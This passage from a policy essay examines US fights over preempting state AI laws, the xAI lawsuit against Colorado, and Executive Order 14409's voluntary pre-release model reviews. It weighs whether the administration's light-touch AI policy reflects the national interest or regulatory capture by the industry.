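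Butler wants a national standard too, provided Congress copies the strongest state protections. Companies would then have a common rule, and courts could settle any direct conflict between state and federal law under the ordinary principle that federal law prevails.

Schruers replied that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state altogether. His best example was online safety law, where some laws require a website to check its users' ages while also restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. Such a conflict is worse than extra paperwork because a company may be unable to obey both rules. The example doesn't come from the frontier AI laws, though, and a company can comply with both California's and New York's.

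Schruers also said that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". States could achieve some of that harmonisation themselves. For audits, he suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If several states accepted the same audit, a company could pay for it once, without preemption. Lawmakers from more than 45 states had already formed a working group on AI policy, and Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that it was trying to write a uniform law on discrimination. They dislike the law it produced, so uniformity alone would not satisfy them.

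### What would replace the state laws?

The proposals since 2025 differ at least as much in what they would put in place as in what they would override.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws regulating AI, for ten years | No new federal AI rules |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Lawsuits against states and limits on their federal funding |
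| White House offer, June 2026 | AI regulation, for three years | Online safety laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope still unpublished | A duty to guard against catastrophe, and federal power to block models |

The moratorium grew out of a "learning period" that Thierer proposed in 2024. He and Frazier cited as a model the 2004 moratorium on certain rules for commercial human spaceflight, but it restrained federal regulators, not the states. House Republicans put the AI moratorium into the 2025 budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

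President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of their federal broadband money, a harsher version of the funding condition in the Action Plan. Within days, Butler pointed out that a president cannot repeal a state law by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

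By June 2026 the White House was offering to back the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and federal age checks in return for a three-year block on state AI regulation, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The offer would have addressed some real public worries. But none of these measures deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, so states would have lost their safety laws in exchange for laws on other subjects.

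The draft that Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, came closer to trading state rules for comparable federal ones. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how it handles the risk of a catastrophe, meaning death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. State attorneys general could enforce the rules, and a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it broke them. Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the states' minimum protections into "a federal ceiling".

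In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers related to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

The Senate draft would regulate the industry much more heavily. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would preempt state laws and give companies a single national rulebook, but it would not be light-touch policy, because it would contain something close to the approval power that Krishnan had ruled out in July.

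### After the midterms

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Supporters of preemption had failed to pass it through a Republican Congress, and from January they will need Democratic votes in both chambers.

Trahan moved first, publishing a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, though not yet the full text. The bill uses "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. This would remove weaker state laws but leave the strict ones, which companies most want to escape. How much of the patchwork remained would depend on how strict the federal law was. If Congress matched the strictest state, as Butler proposes, companies would have one rule until some state went further, but if it set a weaker standard, they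 would face the federal rule and several stronger state rules. Courts might also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective" when one requires faster reports and the other requires audits.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that Congress will pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with compulsory testing and narrower preemption. The morning after the election, Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that President Trump also keeps his veto. If he and the new Congress cannot agree, the state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

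### The Colorado lawsuit

The main court test so far is in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. xAI argued that the act compels speech, is too vague, violates equal protection and regulates companies outside the state, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The last claim is close to Frazier's. Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case, its first move against a state AI law under the December order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

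No judge has ruled on those arguments. On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case until it rules on a preliminary injunction, an early order that would block enforcement. xAI is to request the injunction after the state finishes writing its rules. According to Baker McKenzie, Colorado may not investigate violations of the act that occur before the injunction ruling or within 14 days after it.

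In May, Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The original law, which had become the standard example of a burdensome state rule, never took effect. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. Thierer can cite the retreat as proof that the original law was a mistake, and Richards can cite it as a state correcting its own experiment.

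*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI's suit was still pending when the state scheduled an October hearing on draft rules for the new law. Once Colorado adopts the final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction.

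## Does the policy serve the national interest or the industry?

When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, it sided with a company whose owner, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Critics can see this as returning a favour. Defenders can answer that the department would have opposed the Colorado law whoever had sued first, because it was under a December order to challenge such laws. The facts fit both readings, as is common with accusations of capture.

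### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. The standard example is a licence requirement, which keeps new competitors out. Stigler's article became the founding text of the theory of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

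In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article from his time as executive director of the FTC, Yandle explained how rules that serve private interests win public support. Baptists and bootleggers both want bars closed on Sundays. The Baptists make a respectable moral argument for the closures, and the bootleggers profit by selling illegal liquor when the bars are shut. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, casting researchers worried about the technology as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted licensing as the bootleggers.

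The bootleggers-and-Baptists scheme can also describe deregulation. An investor who would profit from an absence of rules can use the arguments of someone who sincerely fears losing to China. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), Susan Dudley, a former federal regulatory official, found the pattern in every administration she examined, including a deregulatory one, although the moral arguments that won varied between administrations.

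Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They compare it to a murder case: if neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before the killing, the police should question the son, but the quarrel cannot convict him. They ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong.
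2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to cause the shift, effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

An industry's benefiting from a policy is therefore not enough. A road builder gains from a new road that the public also needs.

Stigler's followers mostly studied rules that shut out competitors. Assessing light-touch policy requires a different concept, corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens or blocks rules that would protect the public. In the same volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judged that industries now probably push to shrink regulation considerably more often than to expand it. Abolishing a captured agency may help when the agency protects a cartel, but abolishing a safety rule that an industry has already weakened would give the industry more of what it wanted.

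The law professor James Kwak added the concept of cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's views without bribes or threats, because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same social circles. This describes Washington's AI policy circle well, since many officials came from venture capital or technology companies. But cultural capture is very hard to distinguish from honest agreement, and it fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of intent.

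### Does regulation protect the big companies?

Defenders of the policy argue that safety regulation can serve large incumbents rather than the public. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Kratsios repeated the point in Delhi a year later. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state bills that he said were hurting start-ups.

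History gives this argument some support. Carpenter and Moss write that the American case closest to meeting their standard is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for decades decided which airlines could enter the market. Critics told Congress in 1975 that the board behaved like the manager of a cartel. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss doubt that anyone has fully proved the industry's role.

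The AI laws in dispute look different, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the company had supported exempting smaller developers, as California's SB 53 largely does. A rule that applies only to large developers does little to keep out newcomers. The largest companies have also mostly lobbied against state rules. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million to state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. That spending would be odd if state rules protected Meta. A narrower version of Sacks' charge still holds, because Anthropic could gain on its large rivals if the law made them pay for safety work that it already does.

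### Did the ideas come before the money?

Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation* eight years before ChatGPT's release and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he cannot have written it to protect those companies. In 2017, he and two colleagues at the Mercatus Center argued for applying the book's principle to AI. The Clinton administration had adopted much the same approach to internet commerce in 1997.

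That is good evidence that Thierer believes what he writes, but weaker evidence of why the government listens to him. There are always many people in Washington with sincere, long-held ideas, and money helps determine which of them get staff, publicity and invitations to testify. Technology companies also funded these institutions before the AI boom. Google has for years listed Mercatus, Cato and R Street among the groups that receive its most substantial policy contributions, without publishing the amounts.

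### Is there one industry to do the capturing?

AI companies are fighting each other over regulation, so the government cannot simply be giving the industry what it wants. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums), reported raising $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light, uniform rules. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

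However, Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires only that "elements" of an industry push policy away from the public interest, so one well-connected faction could capture policy over another's objections.

The companies also agree on more than their election spending suggests. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause because the wording was "not precise enough".

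The draft weakens Sacks's argument, because a company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to propose such a weak power to block models. It also supports the critics, because the company most associated with AI safety had drafted a bill to free itself from some state laws. The industry therefore disagrees largely about what Congress should replace those laws with.

### Policies that cost the industry money

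Some of the administration's AI policy follows neither free-market principle nor the companies' wishes. An executive order of July 2025 put into effect the Action Plan's ban on federal purchases of ideologically biased language models. A libertarian would object to the government judging models' output for bias, and no company had asked for the ban. But the rule burdens companies little because it affects only their federal contracts. A government captured by the industry could therefore have adopted it too.

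The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is harder to explain as capture. Early in 2026 it designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Anthropic had wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. A rival gained, but any other company could see that it too might be penalized for refusing the government.

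Chip export controls should be the defenders' best example, because Nvidia loses sales whenever the government enforces them. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president, the administration reversed itself. In August it agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.

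Sacks argued that the reversal served the national interest because Huawei would earn less and improve more slowly if Chinese developers depended on American chips. The argument is coherent, and it follows from the Action Plan's aim of having the world build on American technology. But the Plan also called for tighter chip controls, and computing power is the area where the American lead is clearest. Amodei opposed the sales. A government whose first concern was the race with China would need strong evidence about security before selling China the scarcest input, and a share of the revenue does not provide that evidence.

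### Who pays, and who profits

The critics' most specific evidence concerns Sacks. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, while he was shaping AI policy. The White House had given him ethics waivers, which stated that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets. Sacks denied any conflict and said the article misrepresented his record. His investments meant he could profit from light regulation, but that does not show they changed his advice, since many investors outside government held the same opinions.

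Other officials also came from the industry. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers, and Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. A government that hires no one from the industry will not understand it well, but appointments like these also create the conditions in which Kwak would expect cultural capture.

Companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Donations this large attract attention, but they did not always bring results. OpenAI supported the executive order that Trump refused to sign in May 2026, and the government restricted the company's next model a month later.

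The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato and has long been a leading backer of Mercatus. He dislikes regulation in general and began funding both think tanks long before the AI boom, which supports the defenders' claim that the ideas are older than the boom. Google's contributions are the more relevant conflict of interest. But Google has also funded the Center for Democracy & Technology, which often favours stricter rules for technology companies, so its funding does not reliably predict a group's position.

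Groups that favour regulation have wealthy backers with interests of their own. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic but has since moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also helps lead Public First, the network that received Anthropic's $20 million. That donation is as much a reason to check Carson's arguments as Sacks' investments are to check his.

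### Executive Order 14409

The best-documented test is an order about access to new models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials spent weeks drafting the order in response, and the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to see the president sign it on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

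Sacks, who had left his White House post, had spoken to the president shortly before. Gizmodo reported that he argued companies were already cooperating, federal reviews could slow them down and help China, and a voluntary system could become mandatory. Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also helped persuade him. Musk called this false, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Semafor reported that the opponents had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

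Fortune (2026) reported that two other companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the order's voluntary reviews. Part of Trump's own movement also wanted the order, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to go further and require testing.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. News reports disagree about how much had changed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) called the new version "narrowed" and said the old one had stricter requirements. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) took the same view, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts "nearly identical". Readers can compare the leaked draft directly with the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence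 Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models count as "covered" | Director of the National Security Agency | The same |
| Clause stating that the section authorises no mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
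| Commerce Department's role | Consulted through its standards institute | Consulted through the secretary and the institute |

Both descriptions are partly right, because the text hardly changed but the one substantive change cut the review period by two-thirds. Just Security reported that the licensing disclaimer was new in June, but the leaked May draft already contained it. Axios' source credited Sacks with shortening the review period, keeping the system voluntary and pushing for the disclaimer. If he did secure the voluntary system and the disclaimer, he did so before the May draft leaked.

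The 30 days also run before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit the whole process to 30 days, so the public may have to wait longer.

For Carpenter and Moss's test, a workable definition of the public interest here would be that the government should have enough time to find and help fix dangerous flaws before attackers can use a model, and no more, because delay also has drawbacks. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that scholars could take the public interest from statutes, but Congress has passed none on frontier models. This definition is specific enough for evidence to count against the order. For example, if testers regularly needed 60 days, 30 would be too few.

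No public evidence shows whether cutting the review window from 90 days to 30 moved policy away from the public interest, so this remains unclear. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that companies had recently released six models within three months, so 90-day reviews would have overlapped and might have overwhelmed the testers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry also worried a long window could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries' safety testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, conceded that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast race. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to a memo from the lobbying firm BGR, so 30 looks like a compromise.

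The evidence of industry action is much stronger. A venture capitalist called the president, the president cancelled the signing, and the period shrank. But Axios also reported that Trump himself was not keen on the order, and another source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". Intent is even harder to prove. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires the industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest, and Sacks may well have believed what he said about China. The public record of the episode shows industry influence but does not prove capture.

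Sacks may not have gained much, either. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, called the result a "minor win" for the industry and wrote that Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Thierer attacked the signed order as a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". OpenAI had supported an earlier, longer version of the policy, so Thierer's criticism is some evidence that he does not simply repeat what AI companies want. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

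### From voluntary review to government control

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and a public version of it, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public use as a result. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Stratfor. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July.

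These events are the strongest evidence against capture by the industry as a whole. The companies had negotiated a voluntary system, with a written statement that it did not create a licensing requirement, and within a month the government was deciding when they could release their products. Capture by Anthropic's rivals does not explain this government control well either, because OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later.

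The government's secrecy in using this power raises a different worry. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still secret in mid-October. Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had warned that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. From the free-market side, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) raised the related concern that even voluntary reviews could favour established companies. A second article in Just Security argued that the order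 would likely strengthen both the White House and the industry.

Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that at the end of September Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents while technology executives signed a separate accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies that need the president's approval for their next release have a strong reason to sign what he asks them to sign.

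### What each explanation predicts

If the national interest drives the policy, we would expect the government to accept losses for American companies whenever security requires it, treat competing companies alike and be able to give reasons that outsiders can check. If the industry drives it, we would expect rules to weaken when well-connected companies object and to survive mainly where they cost those companies little.

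Much of the record is consistent with either motive. A government that wanted to beat China and one that wanted to please investors would both favour faster permits for data centres, oppose licensing and try to override state laws. Both would also have had reason to cancel the signing, since Sacks' argument about China and his friends' commercial interests both favoured cancelling it.

The informative cases are those where the national interest and the industry's interests conflict. The government overrode the companies when Mythos appeared to threaten security, as we would expect if the policy served the national interest. But it gave way when Nvidia wanted to sell better chips to China, which industry capture explains more easily. Neither explanation accounts very well for keeping the testing framework secret. Companies need to know the rules they must meet, and the public gains little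 from hiding general procedures once the secret technical tests are removed. Secrecy does, however, help a president who wants to decide case by case and have companies come to him for permission.
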